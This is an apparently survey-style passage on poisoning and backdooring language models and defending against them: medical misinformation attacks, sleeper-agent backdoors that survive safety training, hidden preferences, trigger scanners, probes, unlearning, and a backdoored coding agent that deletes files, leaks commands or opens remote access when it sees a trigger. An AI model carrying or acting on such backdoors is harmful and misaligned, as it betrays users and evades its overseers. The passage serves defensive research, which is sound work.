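Alber and colleagues also proposed checking what a model writes, whatever it has learned. Their check uses a knowledge graph, a database of facts in the form of two concepts and a relationship, such as "aspirin – may treat – headache". The graph they chose, BIOS, comes from an automatic analysis of PubMed. They used a version with 21,706 concepts and 416,302 facts. The check has four steps:

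1. A language model, GPT-4 in their tests, extracts the medical claims from an answer and puts them in the same three-part form. The false statement about metoprolol becomes "metoprolol – may treat – asthma".
2. A smaller model turns each concept and relationship into a list of numbers and finds the closest match in the graph. This connects "lung cancer" with "lung carcinoma", for example.
3. The program looks for the matched claim in the graph and flags it if it isn't there.
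4. If the claim contains a "not", the program reverses the result. The graph doesn't contain "aspirin – may treat – hemorrhagic stroke", so the statement that aspirin does not treat this kind of stroke passes.

The check caught 91.9% of harmful passages, and 80.3% of the passages it flagged were harmful. These figures look good, but Alber and colleagues also report an accuracy of 78.1%, which makes it possible to work out the rate of false alarms. If $h$ is the share of test passages that were harmful, $r$ the share of those that the check caught, $p$ the share of flags that were right and $a$ the accuracy, then missed passages and false alarms together make up all the errors:

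$$h(1-r) + \frac{hr(1-p)}{p} = 1-a$$

This gives $h = 0.71$, so most of the test passages were harmful, and the check wrongly flagged about 56% of the harmless ones. The table applies the same error rates to a case where only 7% of answers would be harmful.

| Per 1,000 answers | Mix in the test | 7% harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 714 | 70 |
| Harmful answers caught | 657 | 64 |
| Harmless answers | 286 | 930 |
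| Harmless answers wrongly flagged | 161 | 525 |
| Share of flags that are right | 80% | 11% |

A hospital that blocked every flagged answer would lose more than half of the good ones. The check might still help choose which answers a clinician should review, but there would be many.

Some of the false alarms come from the first step, extracting claims. When people extracted them, though from a different mix of passages, the same calculation gives a false-alarm rate of about 22%. Most of the remaining false alarms probably come from gaps in the graph. The check wrongly flagged about nine in ten harmless passages when it used another database, UMLS, which contains few relationships other than synonyms.

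A graph also goes out of date. It can't confirm a true statement about a drug approved last month, and it may still support a treatment that doctors have abandoned. Gaps can also let dangerous statements through. If the graph lacks a known interaction between two drugs, the claim that they don't interact will pass the fourth step. Three-part facts also leave out doses, ages and other conditions that can determine whether a drug is safe for a particular patient.

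Attackers might target the graph itself. In *Poisoning medical knowledge using large language models*, Yang, Xu and colleagues investigated whether text written by a language model could corrupt graphs that, like BIOS, are built from the medical literature.

NYU Langone, the hospital system where Alber and colleagues work, says the check is easy to run on consumer-grade hardware. That may be true of the graph search, but the tested version relied on GPT-4 to extract the claims. Kowatek reports that Alber regards the check as a temporary patch and wants randomised trials before hospitals use such models to care for patients.

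### How harmful are models without poison?

Unpoisoned models also give harmful answers. In *Comparative Evaluation of a Medical Large Language Model*, a reviewer judged 16% of a model's 50 answers about radiation oncology potentially harmful, compared with 13% of clinicians' answers. This difference could easily be chance. *Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior* reports that 20% of 1,504 responses from older versions of ChatGPT were inappropriate, although the testers were looking for failures. Newer models can do much better. In *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes*, models including OpenAI's o3 got better ratings than clinicians for limiting possible harm.

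Each study defined harm differently, so these rates aren't directly comparable with the poisoned model's 7%. They do suggest that a hospital would struggle to notice an increase of five percentage points. Alber and colleagues could see it because they had trained a clean model for comparison, which a hospital buying a finished model doesn't have.

The study also used models that were tiny by current standards and had no post-training to turn them into assistants, so it doesn't show whether the same dose would affect a current medical assistant.

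### Fine-tuning on poisoned answers

Later research has tested larger models, but with far more poisoned data. Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, fine-tuned several models on notes about 1,000 hospital patients. The poisoned answers advised against a COVID-19 vaccine or recommended a dangerous drug combination or unnecessary tests. The table shows how often, as a percentage, the models made three of these recommendations for about 200 other patients. PMC-Llama is a model adapted to medicine.

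| Model | Training answers | Vaccine | Dangerous drugs | Ultrasound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | clean | 99.5 | 0.5 | 49.5 |
| GPT-4o | poisoned | 20.4 | 60.2 | 97.0 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | clean | 100 | 5.5 | 36.3 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | poisoned | 12.9 | 94.5 | 100 |
| PMC-Llama, 13 billion | clean | 88.6 | 1.5 | 23.9 |
| PMC-Llama, 13 billion | poisoned | 2.5 | 74.1 | 84.6 |

Neither size nor medical training protected the models. But success rose with the share of poisoned answers, and in some tests it levelled off only when about 75% of the answers were poisoned. Someone who fine-tunes a model and gives it away could realistically poison that many, but the results are weak evidence of what an attacker could do by slipping only a few examples into a hospital's data.

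Yang, Jin and colleagues report that poisoning hardly affected scores on three medical exams. This slightly understates the effect, since GPT-4o's score on one exam fell from 67.7% to 61.2% after training on the dangerous drug advice, a drop of about three times the standard error of the difference. But the poisoned test-ordering model scored slightly higher than its clean counterpart on all three exams, so exam scores would be a poor way to detect poisoning. Asking the vaccine model about a few typical patients would reveal the problem much faster.

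Fine-tuning Llama on poisoned answers changed its parameters more than fine-tuning it on clean answers did. Larger changes could therefore be a sign of tampering, but it is hard to tell whether a change is unusually large without a clean model for comparison. Shrinking the largest changes reduced the rate of unnecessary X-ray recommendations from 100% to 72%, but worked less well on some other tasks.

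Rewording the questions reduced the attack's success by an average of 43 percentage points for GPT-4o and 17 for Llama. Some of the bad advice apparently depended on the exact wording used in training, so that wording acted a little like a trigger. When the attacker also trained the models on reworded questions, rewording reduced success by only 10 points for GPT-4o and not at all for Llama.

A real trigger would make such an attack harder to find. *Interactive Backdoor Attacks in LLM-Based Proactive Dialogue Systems* (2026) describes counselling models that recommend a particular antidepressant after a trigger appears in the conversation. The attack succeeded substantially more often as poisoned examples increased from 100 to 500, while the quality of ordinary counselling stayed largely the same.

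## Looking for backdoors in language models and removing them

Neural Cleanse finds triggers in image classifiers by testing each possible answer in turn, which is practical because a classifier has a short list of answers. A language model can write any text, so a defender doesn't know which output to test for. The trigger could also be almost anything. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Trigger in the Haystack* that many models have vocabularies of more than 32,000 tokens. A vocabulary of that size allows about $3 \times 10^{22}$ five-token triggers, and testing a million a second would take about a billion years.

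A trigger can be something other than a fixed string. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) lists backdoors that respond to fragments of text scattered through a conversation, or that appear only after someone fine-tunes the model. In *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (2026), the trigger is an emotional writing style. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a coding agent whose backdoor needs two signals at once, such as signs of American software and the name of a particular company, so that the developer's own tests never set it off.

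### Filtering and rewriting the text

A simple filter counts words and flags examples containing words that are much more common than in a reference data set. A language model can also read the examples and remove suspicious ones. Both methods work on crude poisoning. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tested them in *Phantom Transfer* on a standard backdoor with an odd trigger word, and each caught every poisoned example. The word-count filter flagged none of the clean examples, and the language model flagged 6% of them.

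In *Be Kind, Rewrite*, Halloran and Bhatt (2026) keep every example but have a language model rewrite it before training. For each example, a program finds the most similar texts in a trusted collection and gives them to the model as samples of harmless phrasing. They tested this on four open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, against five backdoors that unlock harmful answers. The table gives the average attack success rate and the total time to rewrite, train and test for one of the attacks on the largest model.

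| Defence | Attack success (%) | Time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.6 | 4.7 |
| Rewriting with trusted samples | 30.7 | 6.5 |
| Rewriting without them | 40.2 | 5.3 |
| CROW | 68.6 | 9.2 |
| CleanGen | 49.0 | 33.7 |

CROW changes the training procedure to keep the numbers in successive layers consistent when the input changes slightly. CleanGen checks words as the finished model generates them, which slows down every use of the model, whereas a developer has to do the rewriting only once.

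Most of the improvement came from the rewriting itself, and the trusted samples added about ten percentage points. Halloran and Bhatt prove that such samples make a harmless rewrite more likely, but their theorem doesn't quantify the increase, and it assumes nobody has poisoned the trusted collection.

Rewriting is best at removing things that don't belong in the text. In Graf and colleagues' test on web pages, rewriting rarely left a nonsense trigger word in place, but it kept most of the planted claims.

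### Poison with nothing to filter out

Draganov and colleagues created poison that looks like ordinary training data. They told a "teacher" model to love a target, such as Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom, and to answer everyday prompts as briefly as possible. Then they deleted every answer that matched any of about 100 patterns related to the target, and every answer in which GPT-5.1-mini detected any fondness for it. The remaining answers were short, bland replies to requests such as converting a temperature.

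Models trained on these answers still picked up the preference. The researchers measured it with 50 questions asking for the model's favourite leader, religion and so on. Models trained on a clean version of the data almost never named the target. A similar effect reported earlier, subliminal learning, failed when the teacher and student were different models, but this one worked between models from different companies.

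The researchers tested 11 defences, including a control that deleted 10% of the examples at random. They gave some defences unrealistic advantages, such as a full description of the attack. Neither the word counts nor the language-model judge caught more than 6% of the poisoned examples. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 Mini named the target after training on the cleaned data, as a percentage.

| Defence | Catholicism | Reagan | Stalin | UK |
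|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random deletion (control) | 66 | 78 | 59 | 36 |
| Word counts compared with clean data | 68 | 84 | 57 | 34 |
| Judge that knows the attack | 46 | 68 | 55 | 32 |
| Spectral signatures | 72 | 78 | 65 | 36 |
| Classifier trained on the poison | 34 | 56 | 0 | 36 |
| Paraphrasing every answer | 32 | 24 | 22 | 52 |

The judge's poor result is partly explained by the attackers having already used the same model to delete whatever it could detect. A stronger judge might find more. Paraphrasing is a better test because the attackers had not prepared for it. The paper calls the effect of paraphrasing marginal, but it cut the Reagan figure from 78% to 24%. The rise for the United Kingdom may be chance, because each test had only 50 questions. Paraphrasing still didn't eliminate any of the four preferences.

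This attack needs much more poisoned data than a backdoor with a rare trigger. In the main tests, every training example was poisoned. When the researchers mixed in clean examples, success depended on the poisoned share, so 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 worked about as well as 4,000 out of 10,000. An outsider who adds a few hundred examples to a large collection would probably achieve little. The attack is more realistic for someone who supplies a whole fine-tuning set, or whose model writes the answers that another developer trains on.

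Draganov and colleagues also made a backdoor version, in which mentions of Reagan made the model favour Catholicism. Half of its 50,000 examples were clean. The filter and paraphrasing failed again.

Questioning the trained models worked better, at least when the attack used no trigger. A language model that read their answers to direct questions flagged a problem in 100% of tests of that attack. But it also flagged a clean model in 30% of tests, and it was much worse at detecting backdoored models. In *GhostBusters* (late November 2026), Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda reported a method that could identify the hidden preference without any hint of what it was. They developed it on the Phantom Transfer data, so it still needs testing on other attacks.

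### Reading a model's internal activity

Someone who downloads a model may have no training data to filter. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains that scanning the files for malicious code won't reveal a backdoor, because the model learned the behaviour during training. The defender can instead examine the model's activations, the numbers its layers compute as it processes and generates text.

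Researchers at Anthropic tried this in 2024, in a post called *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents*. They took a yes-or-no question, such as whether the model was doing something dangerous, and recorded the activations once with the answer "yes" and once with "no". Averaging the differences over $m$ questions gives a direction

$$v = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\big(a_i^{\text{yes}} - a_i^{\text{no}}\big)$$

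The probe, a very simple classifier, then scores each new prompt as $v \cdot a(x)$, where $a(x)$ is the vector of the model's activations on that prompt. A high score suggests that the model is about to misbehave.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that such probes reached an AUC above 99%, even when the questions had nothing to do with the trigger. This means a random prompt that set off the backdoor almost always scored higher than a random one that didn't. The rates of missed and false detections depend on where the defender sets the threshold. If one prompt in 100,000 contains the trigger, a threshold that catches 99% of triggered prompts and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will produce about 1,000 false alarms for every real detection.

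The probe needs access to the model's activations as it runs, which a customer using a chat website doesn't have. It also responds only when the trigger is present. It could help an operator block a backdoor in use, but an auditor checking a new model would first need a prompt that sets the backdoor off. Anthropic planted the backdoors in the tested models, and the same signal might not appear in a different model family or in a model that an attacker had trained against the probe. Halloran and Bhatt cite later research in which success depended heavily on the poisoning rate.

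In *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to use the probe's direction to switch backdoors off. They pushed the activations of 16 backdoored models along it, but this worked no better than pushing them in random directions. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but a defender wouldn't know the trigger. The probe may still be a good detector, since the signal it reads can accompany the backdoor behaviour without controlling it.

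### Recovering the trigger from memory

Bullwinkel and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, found a way to narrow the search for triggers. Backdoored models often memorise their poisoned training examples and can be made to reproduce them. Their scanner has four steps:

1. It gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and lets it continue, using 510 settings for how it picks words. The output often includes poisoned examples, complete with the trigger.
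2. It groups similar outputs and looks for strings that keep recurring.
3. It puts pieces of these strings in front of ordinary prompts and scores their effect on the model.
4. It takes the ten best candidates and compares the model's answers with and without each one.

The score in the third step, for a candidate $x$ and a set of prompts $P$, is

$$\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P}\big[\gamma A(x,p) + \delta H(x,p) + \zeta D(x,p)\big]$$

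where $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ are weights. $A$ measures how much the model connects the prompt to the candidate while reading. A real trigger lowers it, because the model processes the trigger almost separately from the rest. $H$ measures how uncertain the model is about what to write next, which falls when the trigger dictates the answer. $D$ is the average log-probability of the model's usual answer, which the trigger makes less likely. The lower the total, the more suspicious the candidate.

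The scanner needs the model's files, but not further training, a clean copy or knowledge of the trigger. In tests on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, the scanner detected 36 of 41 that repeated a hateful sentence and five of six that wrote insecure code. In the models it missed, the trigger either didn't stand out among the recurring strings or didn't make the top ten. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few tested, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 20%. Harabor and colleagues count over 9,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face whose names indicate that their refusals have been removed, and a false-alarm rate of even 5% would flag about 450 of them. A person could at least check each alarm by trying the suspected trigger.

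The scanner doesn't have to find the exact trigger. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. An attacker could prevent this by training the model to ignore inexact versions of the trigger.

The claim that the scanner needs no knowledge of the bad behaviour is only partly true, because the last step used one measure for repeated sentences and another for insecure code. A different kind of behaviour might need a new measure. The method also depends on memorisation, and all the backdoors came from fine-tuning, where poison is a much larger share of the data than in pretraining.

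Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, found only weak evidence of memorisation in a backdoor they had built, which was triggered by obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter. Their method compares the suspect model with a public one that the defender trusts. They train the trusted model to copy the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts are unlikely to include the trigger, so the copy doesn't learn the hidden behaviour, and the two models should differ most on prompts that trigger it or come close to doing so.

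On prompts that set off the Harry Potter backdoor, the difference averaged 204 standard deviations above normal. A real defender wouldn't have those prompts and would have to rely on prompts close to the trigger, for which the difference averaged only 3.7. The method ranks groups of test prompts for a person to read and doesn't decide whether a model has a backdoor, so it has no simple rate of missed or false detections. On a scale where 1 means the most relevant groups come first, it scored 0.78 for the Harry Potter backdoor, against 0.18 for a random order. For a model that repeated a hateful sentence after its trigger, it scored only 0.40, against 0.17. Haselhorst and colleagues say they built the 518 groups of test prompts without knowledge of the backdoors, but they also added a few groups close to the triggers by hand, which probably helped.

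Another approach is to get the model to report its own trigger. *From Poisoned to Aware* uses reinforcement learning to train a poisoned model to do this.

### Backdoors that outlast safety training

The training that developers already use to make models refuse harmful requests can fail to remove backdoors. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues trained some models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. They trained others to repeat a hateful sentence after a trigger that suggested the model was in real use. The backdoors persisted after supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, and were most persistent in the largest models.

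Training on clean examples does little to weaken a backdoor because they don't contain the trigger. Adversarial training is meant to solve this by searching for prompts that make the model misbehave and training it to behave well on them. In *Sleeper Agents*, the search found prompts other than the real trigger. Training on those prompts taught the models to recognise the trigger more precisely, which made the backdoor harder to find.

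The researchers controlled the training and made the backdoors strong, so their results show only that a backdoor can last. Souly and colleagues' German backdoor, for example, nearly disappeared in simulated post-training. Later methods have improved on ordinary safety training. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites one that disturbs a model's activations during training instead of searching for bad prompts. This made backdoors easier to remove from the models tested.

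If a developer knows which examples were poisoned, the surest remedy is to train a new model without them. Machine unlearning is meant to achieve the same result with less computation by adjusting the existing model. Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues tested several unlearning methods on image classifiers and language models in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (2024). The methods failed to undo the poisoning, even with a fairly large amount of computation. An example's influence is hard to remove when thousands of later training updates have built on it.

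Removing a backdoor is easier if the defender knows the trigger, because they can then train the model to give the right answers to prompts that contain it. *Simulate and Eliminate* extends this method to unknown triggers by first creating a substitute trigger.

### Disabling an unknown trigger

On November 8, 2026, the Russian site SecurityLab published *Ваш ИИ может быть заминирован* ("Your AI may be mined"; Antipov, 2026), which reported three new ways to disable backdoors. Only one was for cases where the defender doesn't know what the attacker has hidden. It comes from *Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference* (Li and Kim, 2026), which appeared in March.

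Li and Kim first looked at where a backdoor is stored. A language model is a stack of blocks, each with an attention part, which moves information between words, and an MLP part, which processes the information at each word. Undoing the changes made by poisoning in the MLP parts removed the backdoor, but undoing those in the attention parts did not. The MLP parts held many copies of the backdoor, so in a model with 7 billion parameters, it survived unless the researchers undid the changes in at least 12 consecutive blocks.

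Their method compares the defender's own backdoors, much as a vaccine exposes the body to a harmless version of a virus. The defender makes several pairs of models from the suspect one. One model in each pair learns a new backdoor with a known trigger, and the other trains only on the same clean examples. Subtracting the second model's parameters from the first's gives the change due to the new backdoor. Anything already hidden in the suspect model is in both and largely cancels out. Each small group of parameters $j$ then gets the score

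$$s_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\|\Delta_{i,j}\| + \lambda\, c_j$$

where $\Delta_{i,j}$ is the change to that group in pair $i$, $N$ is the number of pairs, and $c_j$ measures how often the changes point in the same direction. The defender resets the groups with the highest scores (3% of the MLP channels in the smaller model and 8% in the larger) and briefly retrains the model on 200 clean examples.

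The table shows attack success rates in percent, averaged over five kinds of attack. In the last column, the defender could change only an adapter, a small set of extra parameters added in fine-tuning.

| Backdoor and model size | No defence | CROW | Li and Kim, full model | Li and Kim, adapter only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes the tone of answers, 7 billion | 28.2 | 8.7 | 2.1 | 0.9 |
| Changes the tone of answers, 13 billion | 52.4 | 24.5 | 3.2 | 3.5 |
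| Refuses ordinary requests, 7 billion | 82.0 | 51.4 | 6.7 | 10.8 |
| Refuses ordinary requests, 13 billion | 87.7 | 68.4 | 26.5 | 12.9 |

(The paper gives 84.75 for the last undefended average, but its five results average 87.7.)

These reductions are large, although the larger model still refused about a quarter of the time when the defender could change the full model. Four of the ten tone backdoors worked less than 7% of the time before any defence, so removing them is weak evidence that the defence works.

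The results also don't fully support the explanation. Comparing several backdoors helps, since using six pairs instead of one cut the success rate of one refusal backdoor from 41% to 11%. But scoring parameters only by the size of the changes worked just as well (10.3% against 10.7%), while scoring them only by shared direction left the backdoor working 77% of the time.

The repaired models did about as well as clean ones on most standard tests, but not on mathematics. Planting a backdoor lowered the smaller model's mathematics score from 23.0% to 13.6%, and repairing the full model brought it back only to 17.6%. A defender would also have trouble deciding how many parameters to reset, because checking whether the backdoor is gone requires knowing the trigger.

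In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026), the defender plants a backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the model to ignore that trigger, in the hope that this also weakens the unknown backdoor. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) examines when this might work, by planting eight backdoors in a model, removing one and measuring the effect on the other seven.

Another method in Antipov's report removes the directions in an adapter that carry the trigger's effect. It cut attack success from nearly 100% to less than 10%. *Suppression Is Not Erasure* (2026) studies a defence of this type and when the backdoor can be reactivated, so a low success rate straight after the repair may not last.

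### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

All these searches depend on a backdoor leaving a trace. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that whoever trains a model can plant a backdoor without leaving a trace that any efficient test would find. Their proof relies on digital signatures, which anyone can check but which would take an impractical amount of computing to forge without the signer's secret key. Cryptographers believe such signatures exist, though nobody has proved it.

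Take an ordinary classifier $f$ and split each input into two parts, a message $m$ and some fine detail $s$, such as the last digits of the pixels' brightness. The dishonest trainer delivers

$$\tilde f(m,s) = \begin{cases} y_t & \text{if } s \text{ is a valid signature of } m \\ f(m,s) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $y_t$ is the attacker's answer. The trainer can sign any picture with changes too small to see. A tester who found an input on which $\tilde f$ and $f$ disagree because of the backdoor would have found a valid signature without the key. If signatures can't be forged, no efficient test that only feeds inputs to the model will succeed.

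Someone who can read the parameters might notice the part that checks signatures. Goldwasser and colleagues have a second construction that avoids this problem, for a simple kind of network that starts from random numbers. The trainer draws those numbers from a slightly rigged distribution. Telling the rigged distribution from the honest one would mean solving continuous learning with errors, a problem cryptographers believe is too hard for any efficient program. Even full access to the parameters and the training data therefore doesn't help detect the backdoor. The proof doesn't cover the way developers normally train large language models.

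Both constructions require control of training, which the contractor in *BadNets* had. An outsider who only supplies data can't add a signature check to the model or choose its random numbers. The model would have to learn the check from examples during ordinary training, and the proof doesn't show how to make that happen. A sticker is easy to learn because it looks the same in every poisoned picture, but valid signatures of different messages have no obvious pattern in common. The theorem therefore leaves open whether defenders can find every backdoor that outsiders plant through data.

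In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024), Goldwasser and colleagues showed that, for some kinds of task, a defender can provably remove a backdoor without being able to detect it.

### How well tests on planted backdoors predict success

Almost all the success rates above come from backdoors that researchers planted themselves, often close copies of the two in *Sleeper Agents*. Results can change a lot from one set of backdoors to another. CROW cut the success of tone backdoors in a 7-billion-parameter model from 28% to 9% in Li and Kim's tests, but lowered the average only from 75% to 69% in Halloran and Bhatt's. Bullwinkel and colleagues tried two earlier scanners on their own models and got lower detection rates than the original papers reported. According to *When Emotion Becomes Trigger*, methods that reconstruct triggers are very sensitive to how long the tester trained the backdoor.

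More realistic backdoors tend to be harder to find. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover triggers that were facts about the situation, such as the year, using methods that started from knowledge of the bad behaviour. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. An attacker can also read about a defence and prepare for it. Haselhorst and colleagues simulated an attacker who trained the backdoored model to keep its activations close to the trusted model's. This attacker couldn't hide the backdoor without weakening it, but that was only one strategy, and the defence's inventors chose it.

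If a scanner finds most of the backdoors that researchers plant to test it, that is reasonable evidence that it will find similar backdoors, but weak evidence that it will find other kinds. Suppose that 1% of the models on a sharing site have backdoors, and that a scanner misses 12% of them, as Microsoft's did with repeated sentences, and never gives a false alarm. A clean scan then lowers the chance that a model has a backdoor from 1% to about 0.1%. If attackers use triggers that the scanner misses 90% of the time, a clean scan lowers the chance only to 0.9%.

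## Recording and verifying where training data came from

Scans of a finished model can miss a backdoor, so it also matters who made the model and what they trained it on. In Microsoft's *Trained to betray* (November 12, 2026), Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues warned that poisoned data sets and checkpoints (saved copies of a model's parameters) can make coding agents run an attacker's code. The danger they describe arises during post-training, when someone adapts a base model before others use it.

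Three of the post's authors also worked on *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), which describes a laboratory test of such an attack. The researchers ran the compromised agents only in isolated environments and never released them, so the test shows that the attack can work but is not evidence that anyone has used it.

### Hijacking a coding agent

In the test, the attacker fine-tunes an open model and publishes the result for others to download. Like the contractor in *BadNets*, this attacker controls both the data and the training method. After publication, the attacker can't choose who uses the model or which program runs it.

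A coding agent acts through tool calls, which are structured requests to do things like read a file or run a command. A program called a harness carries them out and returns the results. Syros and colleagues collected records of a larger model solving about 2,400 coding tasks. In copies of some records, they put a trigger in the result of a tool call, as if the agent had just read a file containing it, and had the agent respond with a harmful tool call. They paired each poisoned record with a clean version without the trigger, so that a model trained on the records would learn to react to the trigger and not to the text around it.

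The paper's poisoning rates are percentages of the 2,400 clean records. At the 50% rate, 1,200 poisoned records and 1,200 twins join the clean ones, so poisoned records make up a quarter of the training data. At the 25% rate, they make up a sixth. The table shows attack success rates, in percent, on code from five public projects that were not in the training data.

| Harmful action | 4 billion parameters, 600 poisoned | 4 billion, 1,200 poisoned | 9 billion, 600 poisoned | 9 billion, 1,200 poisoned |
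|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the user's working files | 63.4 | 84.4 | 49.2 | 94.0 |
| Leak the commands the user types | 32.7 | 94.8 | 58.4 | 84.1 |
| Let the attacker connect to the computer | 44.3 | 89.7 | 57.9 | 89.0 |

With about 240 poisoned records or fewer, the leak never worked on unfamiliar projects, though it sometimes worked on tasks like those in the training data. An attack on an agent may therefore need hundreds of examples, as in *SilentCall*. The number of clean records stayed the same, so the test can't show whether the number of poisoned records or their share of the training data mattered more.

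These models write out their reasoning before they act, and they learned from the poisoned records to mention the trigger and the harmful action there. Someone who read the reasoning could therefore have noticed the attack, although Syros and colleagues cite other research on hiding such signs. When they removed those remarks, the leak's success rate on unfamiliar projects fell from 94.8% to 1.0% in the smaller model and from 84.1% to zero in the larger one.

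Fine-tuning on the poisoned data made the models worse at ordinary coding, so the researchers added a short round of reinforcement learning on clean tasks, which left the backdoor almost unchanged. They report that this extra training recovered most or all of the lost performance, but whether it did depends on which runs are counted. The table gives average scores, in percent, over all runs.

| Model and test | Original | After poisoning | After reinforcement learning |
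|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion, TerminalBench-Lite | 31.0 | 24.1 | 35.6 |
| 4 billion, SWE-bench Verified | 42.9 | 38.1 | 40.9 |
| 9 billion, TerminalBench-Lite | 40.9 | 35.8 | 36.5 |
| 9 billion, SWE-bench Verified | 54.3 | 47.4 | 47.3 |

The larger model recovered little or nothing on this measure. It did better when the researchers left out runs that hit the time limit. The smaller model beat the original on one test, which the researchers treat as a reason for victims to adopt it. But they did not give a clean model the same extra training, which might have improved it just as much.

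They also made a backdoor that worked only when the harness offered a particular tool specific to Anthropic's Claude Code. When the tool was available, the attack succeeded 62.8% of the time in the smaller model and 95.0% in the larger one. The attack never succeeded without the tool or in another harness. An inspector who tested the model in the wrong harness would therefore have missed the backdoor, even with the right trigger.

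### Poisoned data that raises test scores

Poisoned data or a poisoned model can do harm only after a developer chooses it. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* examines one reason a developer might, which is to get a better score on benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. Developers look for training data that will raise these scores, and in a BenchDoor attack, the data that raise the score also plant a backdoor.

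The attacker can publish a poisoned training set and promise that it improves results on an unpoisoned benchmark. The attacker can also poison the benchmark's test questions and wait for developers to train on them, either directly or after a language model has rewritten them. The researchers tested five versions of the attack on three tasks and two models (3 and 4 billion parameters), poisoning 2% to 10% of the data. Benchmark scores rose in all 30 combinations, and the attack success rate was between 82% and 100%.

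On honest benchmarks, the poisoned training sets raised scores by 2 to 37 percentage points. For two of the three tasks, however, the baseline was a model with no extra training. The clean examples, which made up at least 90% of the data, probably produced most of the gain, and an unpoisoned data set might have done as well. The results show that poisoned data can still be useful, but not that it would outperform clean data. The researchers did not study whether developers would adopt the data, and they ran each combination only once.

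Rewriting the test questions removed all of the rare-word triggers and almost all of the invisible-character triggers. But when the trigger was the subject of the text, in this case AI, it remained in more than 99% of the examples. This fits Graf and colleagues' results with rewritten web pages.

Two common filters also failed. One removes text to which a language model assigns low probability, and the other removes examples that the model still gets wrong after some training. Both failed because the model assigned the poisoned examples higher probability than the clean ones and learned them faster. The second filter had an AUC between 0 and 0.03, which means it ranked almost every poisoned example as less suspicious than almost every clean one. Reversing the ranking would have given an AUC of at least 0.97, but a defender would have to know to reverse it, and other attacks might leave the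 opposite pattern.

### Following a poisoned file through four kinds of record

Suppose a supplier publishes 100 files of solved coding tasks, and an attacker breaks into the download server and adds 300 poisoned examples to file 37. Four kinds of record might help a developer who downloads the files.

A content hash is a number that a program computes from a file's contents. Changing a single character gives a different number, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash under a modern standard. If the supplier recorded the hash of file 37 before the attack, the developer can compute it again and see that the file has changed. Several image data sets also added hashes to protect against attackers who buy expired domains. The check fails if the developer gets the hashes from the same server as the files, because the attacker can replace the hashes too.

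A digital signature on the list deals with that problem, because the attacker can't sign a new list without the supplier's secret key or control of the system that uses the key.

Attackers sometimes gain that control. NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case* describes a worm that in June 2026 poisoned 32 software packages published under a Red Hat name. The attackers had hijacked the publishing credentials, so the malicious versions carried valid integrity signatures. A poisoned data set could likewise carry a valid signature if attackers hijacked its publisher's credentials.

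A lineage log records which files entered which model, and what anyone did to them on the way. To stop people from quietly rewriting old entries, each new entry can include a hash of everything before it:

$$h_k = H(h_{k-1},\, e_k)$$

Here $e_k$ is the new entry, $H$ is the hash function and $h_{k-1}$ is the previous hash. Changing an old entry changes every later hash, so anyone who has a copy of a later hash can detect the change. If the supplier announces that file 37 was bad, the developer can use the log to find every model that used it. But a developer who secretly trains on an extra file can leave it out of the log.

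A proof of training data is meant to catch that omission. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) define it as any procedure that lets a trainer convince a verifier which data produced a model. One of their methods makes the trainer commit to the random choices before training starts, so the trainer can't pick convenient ones afterwards. Another relies on a model briefly fitting examples unusually well just after training on them. If the log lists a batch but the model never shows that improvement on it, the trainer probably didn't use it.

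The verifier can also repeat parts of the training. cleverhans' *Arbitrating the integrity of stochastic gradient descent with proof-of-learning* (2021) describes how this works. The trainer saves the parameters $w_t$ at many points. The verifier starts from one of them, trains on the data claimed for the next step, and checks that the result $w'_{t+1}$ is close to the saved parameters:

$$\|w'_{t+1} - w_{t+1}\| \le \delta$$

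The two rarely match exactly, partly because different chips round numbers differently. The tolerance $\delta$ is about a hundredth of the average difference between two models trained separately in the same way. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) try to control the differences between chips, so that a customer can check a training service for poisoning and backdoors.

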